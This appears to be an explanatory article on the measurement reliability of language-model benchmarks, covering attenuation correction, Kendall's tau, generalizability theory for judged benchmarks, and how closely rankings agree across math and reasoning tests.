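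The formula can also show how much noise could hide a real relationship. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how adding irrelevant text to a question changed models' chances of answering it correctly, and whether the same questions were unstable for different models. On MMLU-Pro, the reliability of these measurements was at least 0.75 for all eight models, so a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have appeared as 0.22 or more.

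The correction requires accurate reliabilities. Mistakenly using 0.5 for both tests in the example gives a corrected correlation of 1.2, which is impossible. The errors must also be independent. If two benchmarks use the same software to extract answers, and it misreads one model's format, that model's scores will be too low on both. This shared error can raise the observed correlation, and the correction then inflates it further.

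A forecast has no sampling noise of its own, so only one of the two reliabilities applies, and a perfect forecast's highest possible correlation with the test is the square root of the test's reliability. A good forecast of a leaderboard could therefore match it better than a second leaderboard of the same kind would. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it used language models to predict how people would answer a survey. On one measure, involving respondents' ideology, a model's predictions correlated at 0.47 with the results from half of the respondents, while the two halves correlated at only 0.35 with each other.

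### Why Kendall's tau needs different treatment

According to the survey study, the Spearman-Brown correction and the square-root ceiling are only approximate for rank correlations. For Kendall's tau, the correction for attenuation can be badly wrong. If the scores on both tests follow a joint normal distribution, tau equals (2/π) arcsin *r*. The observed correlation of 0.6 then corresponds to a tau of 0.41, and the corrected correlation of 0.77 to 0.56. Dividing 0.41 by √(0.75 × 0.8), as for an ordinary correlation, gives 0.53, which is too low. Replacing the two reliabilities with the taus that each test would have with a repeat of itself, 0.54 and 0.59, gives 0.73, which is much too high.

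Converting tau to *r*, correcting it and converting it back would work here, but only because the scores are normally distributed. Real leaderboards often have clusters of similar models. Suppose ten models take a test twice, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points:

| True scores of the ten models | Reliability | Expected tau between the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced, 5 points apart | 0.98 | 0.97 |
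| Two groups of five, 40 points apart, with almost no difference within a group | 0.99 | 0.56 |

The second set of models has the higher reliability because the gap between its two groups adds a lot of variance. But 20 of its 45 pairs are within a group, and the order of those pairs is close to random each time. No single reliability figure can correct tau, because tau depends on how the gap in each pair compares with the noise, and reliability depends on the overall spread of scores.

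### How tau grows with the size of a benchmark

A formula for the expected tau has to work pair by pair. *STRABLE* (2026) derives one for tabular machine learning, in which programs learn to predict one column of a table from the others. A benchmark there is a collection of *N* tables, and each table gives each program a score. The derivation treats the tables as independent draws from one large population. If Δ<sub>*ij*</sub> is the true difference between programs *i* and *j*, and σ is the standard deviation of a program's score from table to table, a benchmark puts the pair in the right order with probability

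$$p_{ij} = \Phi\left(\frac{|\Delta_{ij}|\sqrt{N}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two independent benchmarks of the same size agree on a pair if both are right or both are wrong. For *k* programs, the expected tau between the benchmarks is therefore the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all pairs:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}(2p_{ij}-1)^2$$

For agreement with the true ranking, the terms in the sum are not squared. For example, if two programs differ by 1 point and σ is 5 points, a benchmark of 54 tables orders them correctly 85% of the time. This pair adds 0.70 to the sum for agreement with the true ranking and 0.49 to the sum for agreement between two such benchmarks. With 108 tables, these values rise to 0.86 and 0.74. A benchmark is always expected to agree better with the true ranking than with another benchmark of its size.

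*STRABLE* repeatedly drew two separate sets of 54 tables from its 108 and compared the resulting rankings. The average tau was 0.86, so the two rankings ordered about 7% of pairs differently. Extrapolating to two benchmarks of 108 tables each gives a tau of about 0.90. The estimated tau between the full benchmark's ranking and the true ranking is 0.93, with a plausible range of 0.90 to 0.95.

These figures don't show how large tau is on language-model benchmarks, where the gaps and the noise are different, and they hold only for new tables from the same mix. When *STRABLE*'s developers compared rankings on the third of the tables with the most words per cell and the third with the fewest, tau was 0.09. A more general version of the formula gives each pair of programs its own noise level, to allow for programs that suit different kinds of table. A rival that is 20 points behind on average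 can then be harder to beat reliably than one that is 5 points behind, if its gap to the leader varies five times as much from table to table.

### Separating the sources of error

A single reliability figure doesn't show what to fix. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues developed in 1972, divides the variance of scores among models, items, judges and their interactions. For a test with *n<sub>i</sub>* items and *n<sub>j</sub>* judges, the generalizability coefficient is

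$$G = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mj}^2}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mij}^2}{n_i n_j}}$$

The signal, σ<sub>*m*</sub>², is the variance between models. The next term, σ<sub>*mi*</sub>², is large if particular items suit particular models, and σ<sub>*mj*</sub>² is large if particular judges favour particular models. The last term contains everything else, including run noise. Item difficulty and a judge's general strictness are left out because they affect all models equally and so don't change their order. For a test without judges, *G* equals alpha.

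Truong and Koyejo simulate a test in which the four variances are 1.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Putting different numbers of items and judges into the formula gives:

| Items | Judges | *G* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.92 |

Adding two judges improves reliability a great deal, whereas using fifty times as many items barely improves it. Testers call this kind of calculation a decision study, and they do it after a first study estimates the variances. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) extends it to different wordings of the prompt. Items, wordings and repeats all require calls to a model, so a tester with a fixed budget can use more of one and fewer of the others.

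### The error that more items cannot remove

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) applied the theory to benchmarks scored by a language model. The study treats the system, a model with a particular prompt configuration, as the object of measurement. Earlier applications treated the item as the object, so their results describe the quality of the scoring and not the comparison of systems. Nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems from 0 to 5, three times each. The items came from three well-known collections of open-ended requests and a fourth set that Anand built.

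With one judge and an unlimited number of items, every error term vanishes except the interaction between systems and judges, so *G* cannot rise above

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

If a judge happens to like one system's style, more items only measure that preference more precisely. The table gives this ceiling, and the number of judges needed to reach a *G* of 0.8 with 30 items and three repeats:

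| Items | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |

The panel of nine includes a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one, and a second copy of a judge already on the panel. Anand considers the six current models a fairer test, and with them a single judge can exceed 0.8 on three of the four sets. Every panel has a ceiling, but its height depends on which judges are on the panel, so a reliability figure for a judged benchmark means little unless the report names them.

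The ceiling also depends on the scoring instructions. When Anand replaced a generic scoring guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers, the ceiling for the same items, systems and eight judges rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.986, though this part of the study covered only 11 systems. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so a fair comparison has to show each pair in both orders.

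Published differences are often too small for these benchmarks to detect. Anand collected 17 reported improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale. All 17 were below about 0.54 points, the smallest difference that can be distinguished from error with one judge and MT-Bench's usual 80 items.

High reliability didn't guarantee the right order. On SummEval, a set of summaries rated by human experts, going from 10 items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised *G* from 0.711 to 0.959, but tau, which measures agreement with the experts' ranking, rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. Software can also make judges look more consistent than they are. At first, the service that ran the judges was returning stored answers, so 99.8% of the repeated judgments were identical to earlier ones.

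None of this applies to AIME or other tests that a program can mark by exact match. These tests have no judge and therefore no σ<sub>*mj*</sub>², so adding items keeps raising *G*.

### What five models can establish

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 60,112 scored answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. Each model answered directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that add steps around a model or split its task into parts. Gringras then calculated *G* to estimate whether models would keep the same rank on overall safety if the benchmarks or scaffolds changed. For the five models with data on all four benchmarks, *G* was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

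The interval is wide because *G* depends on the variance between models, and there were only five models. The number of answers hardly affects the width. If models' true scores are normally distributed, a 95% interval for a variance estimated from five models runs from about 0.4 to 8.3 times the estimate. With 42 models, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate. Gringras obtained the interval for *G* by drawing five models at random from the original five, with repeats allowed, 10,000 times. More than half of these draws contain three or fewer different models.

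Other reasonable choices changed the estimate substantially. It was 0.58 without the benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 0.37 with a method that could include the sixth model, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions. All three intervals included zero. Gringras concludes that the data don't support using one combined safety score to decide whether to release a model. The data are also compatible with good reliability, so they don't show that such a score is worthless.

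A *G* of 0.25 would be ambiguous even if it were estimated precisely. The largest part of the variance, about 59%, came from models doing relatively well on some benchmarks and badly on others. This variance is counted as error in calculating *G*, although the benchmarks test different things (social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal of harmless requests) and a model may be better at one than another. If so, the individual scores could be accurate, but averaging them would be a mistake.

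### Which models count, and how many there really are

All these coefficients depend on the group of models tested as well as on the test itself. If a test's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10, its reliability is 0.96. For models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same test has a reliability of 0.5. In Anand's study, systems accounted for 16.6% of the variance on the specially built item set, but that share fell to 1.9% among ten current frontier models.

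Item response theory makes this problem visible by giving a separate reliability for each level of ability. For example, if a test has 100 equally difficult items that follow the Rasch model, and abilities in the population have a variance of 1, reliability is 0.96 for language models that solve half of the items, 0.79 for those that solve 95%, and 0.49 for those that solve 98%. Adding easy items would raise the test's average reliability without helping to rank the best models.

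Standard formulas also treat models as independent subjects, but many models on a leaderboard are versions of one another. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.56 across five tasks from eight models, but counts those models as only about five separate lines of training. Including many versions of one family makes a sample look larger than it is, so the intervals around its coefficients are too narrow.

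Including variants of the same model can also change the coefficient. Anand's 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each, and on MT-Bench more than half of the variance between systems came from the configurations. When Anand counted only differences between models as signal, the nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404, which is the relevant figure for someone choosing a model.

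Running the same models more often doesn't solve this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour and found correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs. It warns that this shows stability only within those 25 models, and that generalizing to new ones needs separate evidence. For finding faulty items, Truong and Koyejo cite a recommendation to use 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. An analyst who has many related models can at least resample whole families instead of single models, which gives wider intervals that reflect the uncertainty more accurately.

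## How closely do rankings agree across reasoning and mathematics benchmarks?

Measurement error limits how closely two benchmarks can agree. The cleanest evidence of how closely they do agree comes from *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which ran the same 11 openly available models on 15 benchmarks, with no missing scores. The benchmarks cover three domains, with five in each: mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding. The paper averages each benchmark's Kendall's tau with the other four in its domain. It calls an average above 0.7 high and one between 0.4 and 0.7 moderate.

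Two of the five mathematics benchmarks are new here. OmniMath is a collection of olympiad problems, and AMC consists of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the multiple-choice exams through which students qualify for AIME. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | OmniMath | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 87.0 | 67.2 | 64.8 | 62.0 | 36.7 |
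| Qwen3 8B | 84.6 | 61.9 | 61.8 | 57.1 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.4 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 44.1 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.2 | 40.3 | 8.1 | 10.4 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek distill 32B | 74.6 | 41.8 | 61.8 | 56.2 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek distill 7B | 73.6 | 39.6 | 49.4 | 34.8 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 72.2 | 40.3 | 28.9 | 22.9 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek distill 1.5B | 68.4 | 35.8 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.2 | 26.9 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 23.3 |
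| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.8 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4 | 16.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The "distill" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on answers from its reasoning model R1.

The next table gives the taus that Qian and colleagues published for each pair of benchmarks, beside tau-b recomputed from the scores above.

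| Pair | Published tau | Tau-b from the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench and OmniMath | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 and AMC | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| MATH-500 and OlympiadBench | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| MATH-500 and OmniMath | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AMC and OlympiadBench | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| AMC and OmniMath | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| AIME and OlympiadBench | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| AIME and OmniMath | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| AIME and MATH-500 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
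| AIME and AMC | 0.62 | 0.50 |

OlympiadBench and OmniMath rank the models identically, except that two models tie for second place on OlympiadBench. The rankings on MATH-500 and AMC, which are easier, agree almost as closely. The easier sets agree less with the harder ones, and some of that difference is too large to be noise. For example, Qwen2.5 7B scores 1.6 points higher than the 7B distill model on MATH-500 but 41 points lower on OlympiadBench.

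Hard problems may separate these two models because only one of them learned to reason at length. Grading could also contribute, because Qian and colleagues marked answers by exact match where they could, which penalises a model that writes correct answers in the wrong form. Such errors on both OlympiadBench and OmniMath would have inflated the tau of 0.99 between the two benchmarks.

### Three values for AIME

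AIME 2024 rankings agree least with those from the other mathematics benchmarks, but the size of the gap depends on which published figures are used. In their main results, Qian and colleagues report an average tau of 0.76 for OmniMath, 0.75 for OlympiadBench, 0.70 for both MATH-500 and AMC, and 0.52 for AIME. Their appendix lists four values for AIME, which range from 0.62 to 0.71 and average 0.67. Calculating AIME's average tau directly from the scores gives 0.59.

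The value of 0.52 seems to come from how ties were handled. Ranking tied models in the order the paper lists them reproduces all five averages to two decimal places. Three models each solved 5 of the 30 AIME problems, and the paper lists the 1.5B distill model first, then the 7B, then Qwen2.5 72B. The other four benchmarks rank these three models in the opposite order, so the list order creates three false conflicts with each benchmark. Listing the models in reverse would have raised AIME's average to 0.61.

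The appendix probably uses more than 11 models. Its table for general reasoning includes a tau of 0.74, which is impossible for 11 models without ties. Every value in the table is possible for 14 models, and Qian and colleagues tested three more models elsewhere in the study, all versions of Qwen2.5 without instruction training.

AIME has the lowest average tau in all three versions, but the difference is uncertain. The 95% intervals in the appendix overlap, running from 0.39 to 0.88 for AIME and from 0.61 to 0.91 for OlympiadBench.

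The five general-reasoning benchmarks have no such outlier. They are ARC (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed difficult reasoning tasks), DROP (reading), CommonsenseQA and SIQA (social situations). Their average taus in the main results range from 0.71 for DROP to 0.79 for ARC, and all five are consistent with the scores. The average over pairs of benchmarks is 0.75, close to the 0.73 for mathematics, so in both domains two benchmarks typically disagree on the order of about 7 of the 55 pairs of models.

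### Is AIME different, or only short?

AIME and MATH-500 order 12 pairs of models differently. Eight of these pairs are among six models that each solved three to seven AIME problems. A score of 5 out of 30 has a standard error of about two problems, so another exam of the same kind could easily reorder all six.

Chance could account for most of the disagreement between AIME and OlympiadBench, which have a tau of 0.69. Even if AIME tested exactly the same ability as OlympiadBench, one attempt at its 30 problems would give an expected tau of only about 0.75 to 0.8. This estimate assumes that errors are independent and that the models' true accuracies on AIME are as spread out as their observed scores. AIME's taus of about 0.5 with MATH-500 and AMC need a further explanation. OlympiadBench's own taus with those two are only 0.73 and 0.76, and adding the noise of a 30-problem exam to that difference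 could plausibly lower them to about 0.5.

Difficulty alone is a poor explanation for AIME's weaker agreement with other benchmarks. Two models scored zero on AIME, but the same two scored below 1% on OlympiadBench and OmniMath, whose rankings agree almost perfectly with each other. Those two benchmarks contain many more problems than AIME, and the remaining models' scores on them are well spread out.

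The other four conflicts between AIME and MATH-500 all involve the 32B distill model, which came first on AIME and fifth on MATH-500. It is also the only model that scored higher on AIME than on AMC, which is strange because AMC is the easier exam. The cause may be technical. Qian and colleagues limited every answer to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may be too few for models that reason at length, and AMC's multiple-choice format may have caused errors in reading the models' answers.

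Settings of this kind have also changed results on MathArena. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the current version of MathArena, reports that its team reproduced Claude Opus 4.6's nearly perfect score on AIME 2026, but that the model did poorly on a harder set of competition problems, where it often reached its token limit. Turning on an outdated setting fixed most of the problem. The limit had hardly mattered on problems with shorter solutions, so comparing only the two rankings would have suggested that the model was weak at hard mathematics.

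A fairer test of whether AIME is unusual compares it with other short competitions. For the twelve models that Balunovic and colleagues tested in 2025, the tau-b values are:

| | HMMT | BrUMO | CMIMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| HMMT | | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| BrUMO | | | 0.22 |

Here AIME agrees with the other competitions about as well as they agree with one another. The lowest tau is between BrUMO and CMIMC. Ten of the twelve models scored between 90.0% and 95.8% on BrUMO, a range of seven answers out of 120, whereas scores on CMIMC ran from 58% to 90%. These models are stronger and closer together than the eleven that Qian and colleagues tested, so the two sets of taus are not directly comparable. But nothing in these results suggests that AIME measures something the other competitions don't.

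AIME scores also vary with the exam year. In *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026), one model averaged 67.9% on AIME 2024 and 52.5% on AIME 2025 over 16 runs, and its scores on the 2022, 2023 and 2026 exams fell between those two. Differences in difficulty or contamination could explain the variation, and Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024. One model's results don't show that rankings change between years, but they do show that scores from different years are a poor basis for comparing models.

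### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard for a group of models that they tie or nearly tie at the bottom. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), six models scored 0% on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even though several models in the comparison had competitive scores on GSM8K. Neither AIME exam can order any of the 15 pairs among these six models. Comparing AIME with GSM8K for this group would therefore give a low tau-b, even though the benchmarks rank no two of the six in opposite orders.

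Scores slightly above zero are little better for ranking models. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, using MathArena results. GPT-4o leads by 7.5% to 5.8% on AIME 2025, while GPT-3.5 Turbo leads by 16.7% to 15.8% on BrUMO and 1.7% to 0.8% on HMMT. All three differences are well within the margins of error. Yet the two models do differ in capability. When asked to write questions that other models would accept as valid, GPT-4o succeeded 84% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 18%.

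A test that is too easy can also correlate weakly with others. *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025) compared several benchmarks with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from many academic subjects. The correlation with HLE was about 0.90 for GPQA, 0.87 for AIME 2025, 0.80 for AIME 2024 and 0.75 for MMLU-Pro, but only 0.49 for MATH-500. Among the 11 models with scores on both HLE and MATH-500, a ten-point lead on HLE corresponded to a lead of only 2.7 points on MATH-500, because every model's fitted MATH-500 score was already above 90%.

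These are ordinary correlations between scores, not ranks, and they come from different models than those Qian and colleagues tested. Among small open models, AIME appeared to agree least with the other benchmarks, while among these stronger models it was MATH-500. Still, both results fit the explanation that a benchmark agrees poorly with others when its problems are too hard or too easy to separate the models being tested.

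### Epoch AI's wider comparison

Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, compared a more varied set of tests and included frontier models. It selected benchmarks so that every pair shared at least five models, then calculated Spearman's rho for each pair. The median was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs within the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

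The web page that presents these results is inconsistent. It mentions 17 benchmarks in one place and 15 in another, and one passage gives 0.68 for pairs within a category and 0.79 for pairs between categories. A shorter account, Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated*, gives 15 benchmarks, 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. It also describes scores as "nearly as correlated" across domains as within them, which makes sense only if the figure within domains is larger, so the passage on the web page almost certainly swapped the two figures by mistake. The count of 17 may come from a later update to the chart, since Epoch regularly adds results.

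Within a category, Epoch's benchmarks agree considerably less well than the general-reasoning benchmarks in the study by Qian and colleagues, with a median rho of 0.79 against 0.90. Epoch's median of 0.73 is also a rho, so it isn't directly comparable with the study's average tau of 0.75 for general reasoning. The median tau for those general-reasoning scores is also 0.75, well below their median rho.

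The two studies also differ in which models they compare. Qian and colleagues tested the same 11 models on every benchmark, and those models differ in size by a factor of almost 50, which makes many pairs of models easy to rank. In Epoch's data, each pair of benchmarks covers its own group of models, sometimes as few as five. Two unrelated rankings of five models reach a rho of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so individual correlations can be misleading. The groups also vary in how much their models differ in ability. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering many years of releases, such as METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, will show high correlations, because an old model scores lower than a new one on almost any test.

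Collecting scores from several sources can instead make two benchmarks' rankings look less alike. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, the most demanding part of GPQA, for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and averaged 55%, and it attributes the gap to differences in evaluation settings. A ten-point gap is enough to move a model several places on one benchmark while its place on the other stays the same.

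Despite these differences, the studies find similar agreement between domains. Qian and colleagues give each model's average score in each domain, and these averages yield a rho of 0.69 between mathematics and general reasoning, 0.65 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.92 between general reasoning and knowledge. Mathematics differs most from the other domains because a few models rank differently in it. Llama 3.1 70B is seventh of eleven in mathematics but second in general reasoning, and the 7B distill model is fifth in mathematics but ninth in general reasoning. Averaging five benchmarks removes some noise, so single benchmarks from different domains would probably agree less closely.

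Tests of coding and science show a similar relationship. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond for 34 models from 10 laboratories. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), a much larger study, found an average tau of 0.52 across 24 benchmarks when models were tested as released.

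### Frontier models in 2026

By May 2026, the best models scored so high on AIME and HMMT that the two competitions were nearly useless for comparing them. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, which recommends them mainly for smaller models and for testing new methods. In *Reasoning & General Score on AIME 2026 I*, from the website Wizwand, the scores of six leading models on the first of the two AIME 2026 exams range only from 90.6% to 93.3%, a difference of less than half a problem on a 15-problem exam. The ranking of the same models in Wizwand's *Reasoning on HMMT Feb. 2025* has a tau-b of −0.28 with the AIME ranking, but the scores are too close together for a negative tau to mean much, as with the top five models of 2025.

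The competitions still agree for weaker models. Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on AIME '26 (Score)* and *Mathematical Reasoning on HMMT '26 Feb* cover the same seven open models, whose AIME scores run from 60% to 90%. The two rankings order 2 of the 21 pairs of models differently, which gives a tau of 0.81. Both pairs include Intellect-3, which is third on HMMT but fifth on AIME, where it trails Mistral Small 4 by only a tenth of a point.

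To separate the strongest models, MathArena has added harder tasks. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives scores for seven models on several of them:

| Model | Final-answer competitions | USAMO 2026 | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 74.4 | 66.4 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 95.2 | 67.0 | 37.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 | 58.0 | 4.5 |
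| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5 | 51.2 | 56.2 | 13.7 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1 | 44.6 | 45.0 | 9.2 |

The ranking from final-answer competitions agrees less with rankings from other benchmarks as the task moves away from producing a correct final answer. It has a tau of 0.81 with ArXivMath, which asks for the answers to questions from recent research papers. Tau falls to 0.71 with the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which requires full proofs, and to 0.62 with BrokenArXiv, which measures how often a model avoids "proving" a false statement.

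With seven models, each additional conflicting pair lowers tau by about 0.1, so the trend depends on very few pairs. Most of it comes from Claude Opus 4.6, which is fourth on final answers, fifth on ArXivMath, sixth on USAMO and last on BrokenArXiv. USAMO has only six problems, and *Beyond Benchmarks* cautions against using its proof competitions to compare models. GPT-5.5 comes first in every column, so someone who wanted only the best of these seven models for mathematics would pick it whichever column they used.

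FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of exceptionally difficult mathematics problems, leaves more room for scores to improve than AIME does, but many problems in its first version were faulty. Epoch reports an error rate of 43% for the three lower difficulty tiers and 40% for the highest. It now rescales the old scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. Rescaling makes them easier to compare with scores on other benchmarks, but it doesn't change the ranking because it multiplies every model's score by the same factor. It also can't replace the information that valid problems would have provided.

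Tests that leave enough room for scores to differ can agree very closely, even for recent models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares eight open-weight models, and their order is the same on HLE and GPQA Diamond, which gives a tau of 1. The gaps on HLE are fairly large, with scores from 26.7% to 46.9%. On GPQA Diamond, three neighbouring pairs are only 0.2 or 0.3 points apart, less than one question is worth in a single run of the 198-question test, so the perfect agreement involves some luck. Rankings on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, have a tau of 0.79 with those on each of the other two tests. The report gives AIME 2026 scores for only three of the eight models, all between 97.1% and 99.2%.

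## How far does measured agreement depend on which models are compared?

Developers of a new benchmark often defend it by showing that it ranks models in much the same order as trusted benchmarks. In this method, called benchmark agreement testing, they run a group of models on both tests and report a correlation. They take a high value as evidence that the new test measures the same ability, or that a shortened test can replace the full one. Developers who want to measure something new look for a low value instead.

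The recent paper *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* rates models on how well they answer questions that other models wrote. Its ranking has a tau of 0.71 with AIME 2025, 0.67 with BrUMO and 0.66 with HMMT. The 95% interval for AIME runs from 0.50 to 0.86, which includes the other two values, so the figures don't show which competition's ranking it matches most closely.

A correlation between two benchmarks applies only to the group of models used to calculate it. With a different group, it can rise, disappear or change sign, even though neither benchmark has changed.

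### How an analyst's choices change the verdict

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024), which also appeared as *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, examined more than 40 benchmarks. Its data end in January 2024, so the correlations are out of date. But analysts still face the same choices, and each one could change whether benchmarks appear to agree.

Measured agreement depends on the reference benchmark and on the number of models compared. AlpacaEval 2 agreed closely with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, but only moderately with MT-Bench, although researchers consider both references to measure similar abilities. Kendall's tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models were included. At 0.65, the two benchmarks rank about one pair of models in six in opposite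 orders, and at 0.99, about one pair in two hundred.

Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks agreed less on the order of models that were neighbours in the ranking than on the order of the same number of models drawn at random. The difference was largest in small groups. Tau was just under 0.5 among the weakest models, below 0.2 in the middle and about 0.3 at the top. The weakest models also had the most widely spread scores, which probably made them easier to order. Spread doesn't obviously explain why agreement was lower in the middle than at the top.

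Whether two benchmarks pass a given agreement threshold also depends on the correlation measure. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between scores was consistently higher than tau for the same data, so the same threshold is stricter for tau. Qian and colleagues, for example, call an average tau above 0.7 high. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.7 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.89. Two benchmarks with an ordinary correlation of 0.8 would have a tau of 0.59, so they would pass a threshold of 0.7 only on the ordinary correlation.

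Perlitz and colleagues recommend replacing the single reference with an aggregate of all suitable benchmarks, which ranks each model by its average win rate against the others. They advise using at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range, and also reporting agreement within groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. Instead of a fixed threshold, they compare the new benchmark's agreement with that of other benchmarks:

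$$z = \frac{\text{agreement of the new benchmark} - \text{average agreement of the others}}{\text{standard deviation among the others}}$$

A tau of 0.7 between the new benchmark and the reference is unusually poor agreement if the others average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05 (*z* = −2), but unusually good if they average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 (*z* = 2). The BenchBench software package carries out these steps and supplies scores for the reference benchmarks.

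The procedure makes results steadier and easier to compare, but it favours benchmarks that agree with the established ones. If the established benchmarks share a fault, a new one that avoids it will get a lower *z*. Drawing models from the whole range also tends to produce high overall agreement, so the figures for neighbouring models are more useful to someone choosing between two strong models.

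### Restriction of range

Benchmarks agree less on models of similar ability because of restriction of range, an effect psychologists have long known from entrance exams. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9 over a wide range of models, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The scores predicted for the second benchmark from the first then have a standard deviation of 9 points, and the typical prediction error is 10 × √(1 − 0.9²), or 4.36 points.

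Now keep only a group of models whose scores on the first benchmark are half as spread out. The predictions vary half as much, by 4.5 points, but the error is still 4.36. The correlation falls to 4.5/√(4.5² + 4.36²), or 0.72. In general, if *R* is the correlation in the full group and *u* is the share of the spread that remains, the correlation in the narrower group is

$$r = \frac{uR}{\sqrt{1 - R^2 + u^2R^2}}$$

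This rearranges the standard correction, which R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* page lists as Thorndike Case 2. The last two columns below assume normally distributed scores.

| Spread of the models | Correlation | Tau | Pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 0.71 | 86% |
| Half | 0.72 | 0.51 | 76% |
| A quarter | 0.46 | 0.30 | 65% |

Comparing only frontier models narrows the range of scores. If scores on the first benchmark are normally distributed, their standard deviation in the top half of models is 60% of that for all models, and in the top tenth it is 41%. A correlation of 0.9 across all models then falls to 0.78 in the top half and 0.65 in the top tenth. So two benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing can still rank the best models quite differently.

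*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it predicts the order of the applicants who got in. Similarly, a low correlation among frontier models is poor evidence that a benchmark can't tell strong models from weak ones. But the low figure is the relevant one for a buyer considering only frontier models.

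Comparing models released years apart has the opposite effect. Suppose three generations of models average 30%, 50% and 70% on both of two benchmarks. Within each generation, scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and scores on the two benchmarks are uncorrelated. The correlation across all the models is still 0.91, because later models do better on both benchmarks. Epoch AI's warning about benchmarks that cover many years of releases, mentioned earlier, concerns this effect.

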